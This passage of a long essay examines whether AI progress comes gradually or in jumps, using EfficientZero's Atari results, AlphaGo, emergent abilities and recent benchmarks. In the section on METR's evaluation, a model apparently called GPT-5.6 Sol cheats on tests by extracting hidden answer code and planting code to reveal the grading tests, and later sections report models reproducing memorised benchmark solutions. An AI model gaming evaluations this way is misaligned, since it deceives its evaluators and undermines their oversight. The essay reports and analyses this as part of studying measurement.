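So a fairly small change in the assumed curve changes the estimated gain from one everybody agreed was unremarkable to one near the hundredfold end of the range Yudkowsky had first imagined.

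Two published results for MuZero Reanalyze narrow the range a little. Its median score was 22.7% after 400,000 frames and 731% after 200 million. If its learning only slowed over time, it needed at least 4.8 times as many frames as EfficientZero to reach EfficientZero's median of 109% (109.0/22.7 = 4.8). A straight line between the two results passes 109% at about 25 million frames, and a flattening curve would reach it sooner, so MuZero Reanalyze needed at most about 62 times as many frames.

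These bounds are rough because the higher score covers 57 games instead of 26, Ye and colleagues ran a version of MuZero with much smaller networks, and learning in some games starts slowly. Still, fourfold looks closer to the bottom of the plausible range than the middle. Christiano himself suspected the true figure was higher.

Gwern also chose MuZero as the reference, although SPR was the previous best. On the same straight-line assumption, SPR would have needed only 2.8 times the experience. MuZero was about two years old and SPR sixteen months old, so the figures for both work out to roughly a doubling each year, the rate Yudkowsky called standard for software when he withdrew his claim. His retraction therefore also depended on the straight-line assumption. Assuming a square root instead, the gain over MuZero would have been nearly fourfold a year.

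### Atari 100k after 2021

Later results make EfficientZero look more exceptional than it did at the time. In 2023 *Bigger, Better, Faster*, by SPR's first author Max Schwarzer and his colleagues, described a system with a mean of about 2.25 and a median of about 0.92. It beat EfficientZero on the mean but not the median. In 2024 some of EfficientZero's developers published a second version, with a mean of about 2.43 and a median of about 1.29.

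The best mean rose 2.8-fold in the sixteen months before November 2021, then by about a quarter over the next two years and four months. The step in 2021 stands out on a graph that runs to 2024.

That doesn't make it a leap in the technology, because a quite different method reached about the same level within two years. The 2023 system developed SPR's approach with a larger network and heavier reuse of old data, and it did no tree search. The slowdown may also reflect a loss of interest. Once a system had passed the human average, beating the record was a less exciting goal, and many researchers worked instead on systems that learned good models of a game. Nobody had this information in 2021, so it can't show that anyone should have been surprised then.

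### Measuring a jump in years

People who want to compare Atari with chess or ships need a measure that doesn't depend on points or frames. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, developed one for AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It expresses a jump as the number of years by which progress arrived early:

size of jump = (new progress / earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

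In AI Impacts' example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" at ten years and "large" at a hundred.

The result depends on the curve drawn through the earlier points, and AI Impacts (2019) leaves that choice to the researcher's judgement. For example, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped ten or more years ahead of a linear or exponential trend eleven times between 1637 and 1876, but never jumped that far ahead of a hyperbola, which bends upwards faster than an exponential curve. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, was about 400 years early by an exponential trend in warship size and 11 or 13 years early by the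 hyperbola.

Here is the same calculation for EfficientZero, with the step from SimPLe to SPR as the earlier trend.

| | Steady yearly amount | Steady yearly percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0 years early | 0.1 years late |
| Mean | 5.0 years early | 1.6 years early |

None of the four figures comes near ten years, but that is a very demanding threshold in a field that moves this fast. To be ten years ahead of a trend in which the median nearly triples every sixteen months, a result would need a median more than 3,000 times the human level, which is impossible in most of these games. In a field that has hardly moved for a century, though, a modest improvement can count as a large jump. The measure works best for long, fairly slow trends, and the Atari 100k trend was short and fast.

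AI Impacts found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. It had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain such jumps, so it treats this share as something like an upper bound on how common they are. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years early in energy per unit of weight, though it isn't clear that they were ahead of trend in energy per dollar. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, was less than ten years early on the ImageNet benchmark. As with EfficientZero, the benchmark was only about two years old, so there was little trend to break. The ratings of the best chess programs rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, and *Historic trends in chess AI* singles out one irregularity, a four-year jump in 2008.

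### AlphaGo

AI Impacts' finished case studies do not include Go, but Christiano made a similar calculation in September 2021, when Yudkowsky was citing AlphaGo as an example of a broken trend. He measured strength in Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Go players often describe gaps in strength in "stones", after the handicap stones given to the weaker player, and DeepMind treated one stone as 230 Elo points.

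By Christiano's figures, Go programs had improved by about a stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, and one of those stones came from better hardware, so it was close to the trend. DeepMind's best later version was far above the trend, at about 3,200 Elo points over the 2012 program. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five, so it came eleven years early. After adjusting for hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, Christiano's best guess was about ten years early.

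That is on the border of what AI Impacts calls substantial, and Christiano admitted it was much larger than his first guess of five years. The trend is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* notes that the developer of one early Go program warned that the older ratings are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

In March 2016, the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, Brundage had argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that a good deal of the program's lead came from hardware. The largest version ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more than any earlier Go program he knew of. DeepMind had also tested smaller versions. One with a single graphics processor and 48 ordinary ones was only slightly stronger than the established programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps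 no stronger than the newest Zen. Adding hardware took AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000. At Christiano's rate of 200 points a year, that is at least four years of progress without any change to the algorithm.

Brundage wanted to adjust for data and effort as well. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games, and its team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. He proposed keeping separate records for small teams with little computing power and large teams with a lot of it. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes these categories. He also pointed to a forecast by Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years. That was about a year too early, while some experts had been saying it would take another decade.

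These adjustments are useful for comparing algorithms. To judge whether DeepMind's ideas were far better than everyone else's, we should subtract what it gained from buying more processors. But we should count those gains when asking whether an AI system can suddenly become much stronger than anything before it. The record rose sharply when a rich company decided to take Go seriously. Christiano's view allows for that, since his rule applies to crowded fields and few people had been working on Go, but this may not reassure someone who has to prepare for such a system.

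Hardware probably explains little of EfficientZero's lead over MuZero, because Ye and colleagues ran MuZero themselves with the same settings. EfficientZero's correction for stale data doubles part of the computation, but without it the median score was still 0.836, against MuZero's 0.227. Computing power may explain part of the lead over SPR, which did no tree search. Christiano expected that adding MuZero's search to SPR would let it learn from less experience but require more computation.

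### Sudden scores from steady improvement

A scoring rule can also produce a jump by itself. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities" in language models, which were nearly absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring rules had produced these jumps.

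Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If each row is a new model, the models improve steadily at the steps from 50% to 70%, but the score on a test with a hundred tasks would barely change. Between 80% and 99%, the score climbs from about 11% to 90%. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might think the later models had acquired a new ability.

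Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic problems. When they gave models in the GPT-3 family partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the abrupt rise turned into a fairly smooth one. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranked the correct choice first. They also used similarly harsh rules to make image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

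Jason Wei, who had led the best-known paper on emergent abilities, replied that the harsh score is often the one people care about. People want a sum to be exactly right, for example. He seems right to me about usefulness, and his point fits Yudkowsky's worry that a system's effects may arrive suddenly even when something inside it has improved smoothly. But it doesn't support the claim that nobody could have predicted the change, because p was rising all along.

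Other replies question whether the smooth quantity always exists. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by their prediction error instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the error fell below a certain value, then began to rise, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. In the same year Schaeffer and a larger group examined why multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast. They found that the score depends on both the probability a model gives the right answer and the probability it gives each of the wrong answers offered, and the second is much less regular.

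Scoring rules therefore explain many sudden rises, but probably not all. They don't explain EfficientZero's rise, because Atari points already give partial credit. In Breakout, for example, the score goes up with every brick broken.

### Can someone always find a smooth measure afterwards?

A defender of gradual progress who can choose the measure and the curve this freely may seem unable to lose. They can switch to the median if the mean jumps, or to ratios if differences jump, and if nothing else works, they can fit a steeper curve, as happened with the warships. Yudkowsky raised this worry about Go. He thought Elo was the obvious measure, and when Christiano used stones instead, Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched in hindsight for a unit that made AlphaGo look predictable.

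Christiano had a good answer in that case. Each of his stones was worth a fixed number of Elo points, so the choice of unit didn't change the shape of the trend. His graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed, so nobody can have chosen the measure to explain AlphaGo away. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), which he cited for the rate of progress, was older still, and it found that improvements in the areas it covered tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over a scale of years.

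The objection is stronger when people choose the measure after seeing the result, and it applies equally to people who want to find a jump. An advocate of sudden progress could report the rise in EfficientZero's mean as a difference and include Breakout. A reader who sees only the number that suits one side should ask what the other three would have been.

A scale on which progress looks smooth is also of little use unless it helps to predict the next result, because almost any series of results will look smooth on some scale. The accuracy p in the ten-step example does help. Someone who had seen it rise from 50% to 80% in equal increments could have predicted 90% for the next model, and so a score of about 35% on the full task, before anyone tested it. The hyperbola for warships would be more convincing if somebody had drawn it in 1800 and it had fitted the ships of the next 76 years.

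AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that jumps of more than about ten years seem rare on "natural and desirable metrics". That restriction is sensible, because an investigator who tries enough odd quantities will find a jump somewhere. But people can still disagree about which metrics are natural. For example, the median of 26 scores, each divided by one human's margin over random play, is not obviously a natural metric.

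The number of frames MuZero needs to catch up is a better measure. Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed on it before either had an estimate, so neither could have picked it to suit the answer. Unfortunately, there was no answer. The author Yudkowsky emailed thought a single run of 200 million frames might take several days or longer. If the rough bounds above are right, MuZero would have reached EfficientZero's level within an eighth of those frames.

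## Can the measured result be trusted?

All these calculations assume that EfficientZero's published mean of 1.943 and median of 1.090 are accurate. The paper's text still gives 1.904 and 1.160, which are left over from its first version. Ye and colleagues labelled those older scores "32 seeds" (a seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices), but they seem to have meant 32 test games played by a single trained system, since their list of settings also specifies 32 test episodes. For the later version, they trained three systems on each game, tested each system 32 times and averaged the results to get the new figures.

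They also list the three runs separately. The means and medians below are human-normalised.

| | Asterix | Up'n Down | Mean of 26 games | Median of 26 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 18,421.9 | 22,717.5 | 1.92 | 1.16 |
| Run 2 | 43,220.2 | 8,095.6 | 1.99 | 0.91 |
| Run 3 | 15,031.3 | 20,979.4 | 1.92 | 1.09 |
| Human | 8,503.3 | 11,693.2 | 1 | 1 |

The low median in run 2 is due almost entirely to Up'n Down. The system did badly at that game, so Freeway, at 0.74, became one of the two middle scores. With a typical Up'n Down score, the median would have been 1.10. The three Q*bert scores in the list average 14,448.5, but the results table has 13,781.9. Using the listed average would raise the published median from 1.09 to about 1.12.

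If Ye and colleagues had published only run 2, they couldn't have said that EfficientZero beat the human on both averages. But the argument about Christiano's view would hardly have changed. The three runs' medians are 2.2 to 2.8 times SPR's, and whether a rise of that size was on trend depended much more on the choice of units than on the choice of run.

The ablation results are less certain. When Ye and colleagues moved to three runs for the full system, they left the scores for MuZero and the ablated versions unchanged. EfficientZero without the consistency loss scores 237.4 in Breakout in one table and 12.0 in another, where training stopped after 100,000 steps instead of 120,000. Either the last sixth of training makes a large difference in that game or scores vary a great deal between runs. The fall in the median from 1.09 to 0.34 without the consistency loss is probably too large to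 be due to chance. The fall to 0.836 without the stale-data correction could be due to chance, because one run of the full system scored only 0.91.

### How many runs are enough?

Runs differ because a program starts with random network weights and explores partly at random. A lucky early discovery changes what it experiences next, and two hours of play leave little time to recover from a bad start. Three months before EfficientZero appeared, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured how much these differences matter on Atari 100k in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five systems, including SPR, 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a paper with three, five or ten runs might have reported.

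Most published results on the benchmark used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers needed about 50 to 100 to estimate a median reliably, which was impractical for most of them. In one test, they compared the algorithm SPR with a hypothetical version whose scores were higher by a fixed percentage. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. When they compared SPR with itself, the two medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs each.

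Some apparent gains also came from how researchers reported scores. Researchers usually report how well a system plays at the end of training, but some groups reported its best score during training. CURL's developers used a protocol like this. When Agarwal and colleagues applied it to DER, a retuned version of Rainbow, DER scored far above CURL's published result. They concluded that DER was the better system, although the published medians had put CURL ahead.

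Since few groups can train a system 100 times, Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting a confidence interval with every score, calculated using the stratified bootstrap. For each game, a computer randomly draws as many runs as the researchers have, allowing repeats. It then calculates an overall score from the runs drawn for all the games. It does this thousands of times, and the confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting scores.

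They also proposed replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from every game and every run, drops the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. This average uses half of all the scores instead of the two in the middle, and a huge Breakout score can't dominate it. For the runs that Ye and colleagues list, it is about 1.02, or roughly human level.

Ye and colleagues added bootstrap intervals to the later version of their paper and reported that EfficientZero was significantly better than its rivals. But with three runs, the bootstrap has only three scores per game to resample, and Agarwal and colleagues had found that such intervals are too narrow. This matters little for a lead as large as EfficientZero's over SPR.

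Measurement error matters more for small steps, and the case for gradual progress relies on small steps. Between SimPLe's median of 0.144 and SPR's 0.415, researchers published medians of 0.175, 0.204 and 0.268. This apparently steady climb includes CURL's 0.175, which came from the more generous protocol, and the 0.204 of another retuned Rainbow, which Agarwal and colleagues thought might be worse than DER despite its higher published score. Someone who counted each of these results as a modest advance in favour of Christiano's view may have mistaken some noise for progress.

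### A fair chance for the older method

The other retuned Rainbow came from Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*. SimPLe's developers had reported that it needed far less experience than existing methods, and people credited its video model of the game. Kielak suspected that the advantage came just from more training on the same experience. SimPLe took at least 800,000 simulated steps after every 6,400 real ones, whereas Rainbow normally updated its network once every four real steps.

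Kielak therefore let Rainbow update eight times per step, 32 times as often as before, and adjusted a few other settings. With the same limit on real experience, the retuned Rainbow beat SimPLe in 13 of the 26 games and lost the other 13. Its median was 20.4% of the human score, against 10.2% for SimPLe by Kielak's figures. It also finished training within a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

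This is strong evidence that the original comparison was unfair, but it doesn't show that the video model was useless. SimPLe still had a much higher mean in Ye and colleagues' table, at 0.443 to 0.264. Kielak also chose eight updates because that number worked best, which gives the older method a slight advantage too.

The correction changes what we can infer about progress from SimPLe's result. A new idea that suddenly let systems learn from much less data would fit Yudkowsky's picture of a missing piece. But if an existing algorithm could do about as well with more updates, the old record was low mainly because nobody had tried to raise it, which is what Christiano expects in a field few people are working on.

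But the same correction makes EfficientZero's result more surprising. Rainbow was available by 2018. If someone had tried Kielak's settings then, the best median would have started at about 0.20 and taken about two and a half years to double to SPR's 0.415. At that rate, it would have reached only about 0.60 by November 2021, but EfficientZero reached 1.09.

EfficientZero's own comparison with MuZero has a similar weakness. Ye and colleagues ran their own version of MuZero with EfficientZero's settings, which isolated the effect of their three changes but didn't show how well MuZero could do if a team tuned it for two hours of play. If that tuning had doubled MuZero's mean score, Gwern's straight-line estimate would fall from about fourfold to about twofold, and the claim that a small team left DeepMind far behind would be even weaker. EfficientZero's lead over SPR wouldn't change, because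 SPR's developers had designed and tuned it for this benchmark.

### One model, two harnesses

More recent benchmarks test language models, which need extra software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model the screen, sends the model's moves to the game and controls what information is kept from one move to the next.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and a player scores well by solving them in few actions compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

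The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result in the Standard harness.

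OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and so had to work out the game again each time. Sol also lost its oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize later found the same kind of gain with Astra.

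ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies and now reports both figures. Many people mixed them up. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, explains that the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that it had published the comparison too.

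The mixed comparison gives a gain of 92 points, and the like-for-like one gives 55. The other 37 points come from the harness, the software around the model. If ARC Prize had switched harnesses between two equally capable models, its chart would still have shown a leap. Someone arguing for sudden progress could still call the remaining 55 points a leap, and ARC Prize itself described Astra as a "step-function change".

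The right harness depends on the theory. To test a claim about how fast models improve, we should keep the harness fixed. Someone worried about sudden jumps in what an AI system can do in the world has more reason to use the best harness available, because an easy change to a model's memory could be the kind of missing piece Yudkowsky has in mind. Even then, the older model should also be tested with its best harness.

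### What to do about cheating

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress in time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon on a set of software tasks and found that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work.

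The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that takes a shortcut might still have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it may not be able to do honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks to measure anything. METR therefore considers none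 of the three figures robust.

These figures support very different conclusions about progress. A horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That would look like ordinary progress or even a pause, while a horizon of over 270 hours would look like a huge leap.

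METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a reasonable way to judge how dangerous one model is. But a figure chosen partly because it fits the trend can't then count as evidence that progress stayed on trend.

The evaluation was also less independent because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the staff were checking for confidential information and that their review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

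### Faulty and leaked questions

A benchmark can also contain bad questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The model is given a description of a fault and has to change the code, and it passes if its solution satisfies hidden tests. Between August 2025 and February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. A critic of the scaling hypothesis could have taken this as a sign of diminishing returns from larger models.

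OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, examined it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't specify.

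In total, 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so the best score was already close to the limit. Much of the apparent slowdown may therefore have come from the faulty problems.

Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

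OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the required change from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the score had risen in the previous six months. Memorization makes the 80.9% too high as a measure of programming ability, though it is also too low for a separate reason, so we can't infer from it that progress had slowed.

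OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which looks more like a leap than a plateau. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that investigators using AI agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and human reviewers put the number at 249.

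The best model passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 are sound even by the lower count of broken tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the tasks in that count had lax tests that accepted incomplete work, so the model must have passed at least 26 tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have known. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

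Still, the broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. The 200 tasks make up 27.4% of the benchmark, so even if the first model failed all of them and the latest passed them all, nearly 30 of the 57 points would have come from sound tasks. Using the human reviewers' count of broken tasks, the figure would be about 23 points. Either is rapid progress for eight months, provided that the models hadn't seen the answers to the sound tasks as well.

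### What a second test could settle

EfficientZero is the easiest of these results to check. Its code is public, and a full run over the 26 games takes about 730 hours on one graphics processor. Ten runs would take 30 processors about ten days, and would give a much better estimate of the median and show whether it is above the human level. All three existing runs doubled SPR's median, so luck is already unlikely to explain the size of the lead.

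To find out whether MuZero had a fair chance, a team that wanted it to win would have to tune it under the same limit. Repeating the same comparison wouldn't show this. Running the older method for longer would also provide the missing ratio of frames that Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed to use.

ARC Prize could find out how much of Astra's advantage comes from the model by running GPT-5.6 Sol in the Provider Adapter on the same unpublished games. If Sol's score rose by the same proportion as it did on the public games, it would reach only about 22%, and the gap between the two models would be wider than in the Standard harness.

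An independent laboratory could repeat METR's test perfectly and still get the same three answers. METR would have to close the loopholes and give Sol the tasks again, so that it either solved them honestly or failed. METR would also need longer tasks, because its current ones can't measure horizons of hundreds of hours, whether or not a model cheats.

Researchers could compare the old and new models on only the 531 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI's investigators did not call broken. A similar gap would show that faulty tests had not produced the rise, but it wouldn't rule out memorised solutions, because those tasks are public too. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new problems specifically for testing models. If they keep the problems private until the test, a model can't have learned the answers in advance.

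## Does the score measure what the theory is about?

Even if EfficientZero's scores are accurate, they count against a theory only if the theory is about something Atari 100k measures. Christiano's view is about how research progresses, so a video-game score bears on it only indirectly. In November 2021 people also used the result against a theory about learning itself. According to this theory, deep-learning systems need far more experience than people do, so training one to human level will be very slow and expensive.

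There was plenty of evidence for this. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, noted that OpenAI's Dota program had played for the equivalent of 7,000 years, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3 had read 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years. It was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language.

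### Horizon length

Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when someone could afford to train a transformative model ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). She estimated the computation needed with a formula:

training computation = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the work that corresponds to one second of human thought. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. K and α are constants, and KPᵅ is the number of data points the model has to learn from.

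H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long each data point lasts. Cotra defines it as how much data the model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change has made the model better or worse (quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*). For a model that answers customers' calls, a sentence or two is often enough. For a model learning to run a company, it might take years to see whether a decision was good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes a long horizon as one where a single data point lasts multiple years.

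Cotra's central estimates were about 10¹⁶ for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ for P. If K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, as in one of her worked examples, the model needs about 650 trillion data points. The total training compute then depends on H.

| Effective horizon length | Operations needed for training |
|---|---|
| One second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ |
| One hour | 2.3 × 10³⁴ |
| One year | 2 × 10³⁸ |

Even the first figure is tens of millions of times the computation OpenAI used for GPT-3. Cotra considered values of H from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

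A more sample-efficient learner needs fewer data points, which directly reduces the total in this forecast. Sample efficiency also affects Cotra's main reason for taking long horizons seriously. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training networks by many small corrections, was far less efficient than that and had not improved dramatically in decades. She therefore thought it "relatively unlikely" that researchers would design by hand an algorithm with roughly human sample efficiency.

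Instead, she expected developers to use meta-learning, in which a simple training method searches for a model that contains a better learning method. Evolution seems to have done something similar with animals. But each test of whether one animal learned better than another took a generation, often months or years, so each data point in meta-learning might take that long to collect too.

Her example of something meta-learning hadn't yet achieved was learning a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with at least three billion parameters:

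3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)⁰·⁸ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

(Her printed formula has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters should be, but her total is consistent with three billion parameters.) She estimated the cost at $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

### What EfficientZero seemed to refute

Sixteen months later, a hand-designed algorithm learned video games in two hours each and scored above the human in 14 of 26. One participant in the online discussion estimated the training cost at about $3.50 per game. At that price, $200 million would have covered 57 million games, though the algorithm could learn only one at a time, whereas Cotra's imagined model would have been able to pick up any new game. The result therefore contradicted something she had written in advance, in the area she had used as an example. Few benchmark results are this relevant to a theory.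 But she had only written "relatively unlikely", and she had also given reasons why the horizon might be short.

The same participant then argued that long-horizon tasks might be affordable by 2030. EfficientZero's two hours of play amount to about a thousand seven-second clips. If a thousand data points were also enough for some economically important or dangerous task, and each lasted 20,000 hours, the total would be 20 million hours, or ten million times EfficientZero's experience. If hardware became a hundred times cheaper and a company ran $10 billion worth of it for 100 days, it would have ten billion times EfficientZero's computation, enough to also make the network a thousand times larger.

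The participant called this argument crude, and its weak point is the figure of a thousand data points. In Cotra's formula, a network a thousand times larger needs about 250 times as many data points. Atari also gives us little reason to think a thousand examples would be enough to learn a much more complicated task.

Most of the famous game-playing systems had learned without a model of their environment, but EfficientZero learned a model and planned with it. Another participant said that if someone applied a similar method to a big problem such as StarCraft or Minecraft within 18 months and found a similar gain in sample efficiency, that would be further evidence against the long-horizon forecast.

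The deadline fell in about May 2023. In January of that year, Danijar Hafner and colleagues announced DreamerV3, which also learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, though it does no tree search. It was the first system to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human demonstrations, a task that takes thousands of decisions with few rewards. Because it was the first, there was no earlier result to compare it with, and nobody seems to have reported a comparable gain in StarCraft. Dreamer 4 made a clearer gain in 2025. It learned to collect diamonds from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game during training, and did better than systems that had used a hundred times as much data. So the test succeeded only in part, and some of that success came after the deadline.

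Cotra's forecast did prove too slow, but apparently for a different reason. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, says her central date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. It attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, and later estimates put it at about 200%. Together with more spending and cheaper chips, this made the effective computation available for training grow by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

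According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the horizon length hardly mattered, because Cotra averaged over several possibilities and the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. That may be true of her average, but for someone who had to choose between a one-second and a one-year horizon, the totals would differ by a factor of about 30 million, which is more than seven years of growth even at the faster rate. EfficientZero's achievement was learning from less experience, not using less computation. Anyone who abandoned the forecast in 2021 because of EfficientZero would have been right about the date, but for a reason that had little to do with the forecast's main error.

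### What the score leaves out

EfficientZero trained a new network for each game. The network trained on Pong couldn't play Breakout, and learning Pong didn't help the program learn the next game. Cotra was writing about a single model that could learn new skills in a large part of the economy, so 26 single-game networks are a poor match for that model.

The comparison with people is also unfair to the program. A person who starts a new platform game already expects things to fall down, ladders to be climbable and spikes to be dangerous. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in such a game so that players couldn't use this knowledge, and the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. EfficientZero starts with random numbers in its network, so in its two hours it has to learn much of what the human player learned in childhood.

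The 26 games also leave out some of the hardest Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, so a program that learns from points has almost nothing to learn from. Atari 100k's designers chose games that existing methods could already learn with enough play. One game with similarly rare rewards, Private Eye, is included. EfficientZero scored about 100 points on it and the human nearly 70,000. That failure barely affects the headline figures, because it adds roughly zero to the mean and only moves the median down by one place.

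Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the brain, objected to how people were counting experience. He imagined playing a chess program for fifteen minutes, long enough to be sure of the rules, then sitting in a chair for 8,000 years and playing against himself in his head. He would then be good at chess after fifteen minutes of play only in the sense that EfficientZero was good at Atari after so little play.

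The real ratio is less extreme but still large. EfficientZero's search adds about 50 imagined states before each of its 100,000 moves, for a total of five million states, equivalent to over 90 hours of play. It also repeats searches on old records throughout training, which adds many more states.

Gwern replied that the program alternates between imagined and real play, so it is more like someone who practises alone for a year, plays one quick game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and then goes back to practising. He added that if people can't learn efficiently by imagining games, that is a human weakness. People may also rehearse more than they realise, for example in dreams, so nobody knows how much imagined experience to count for them.

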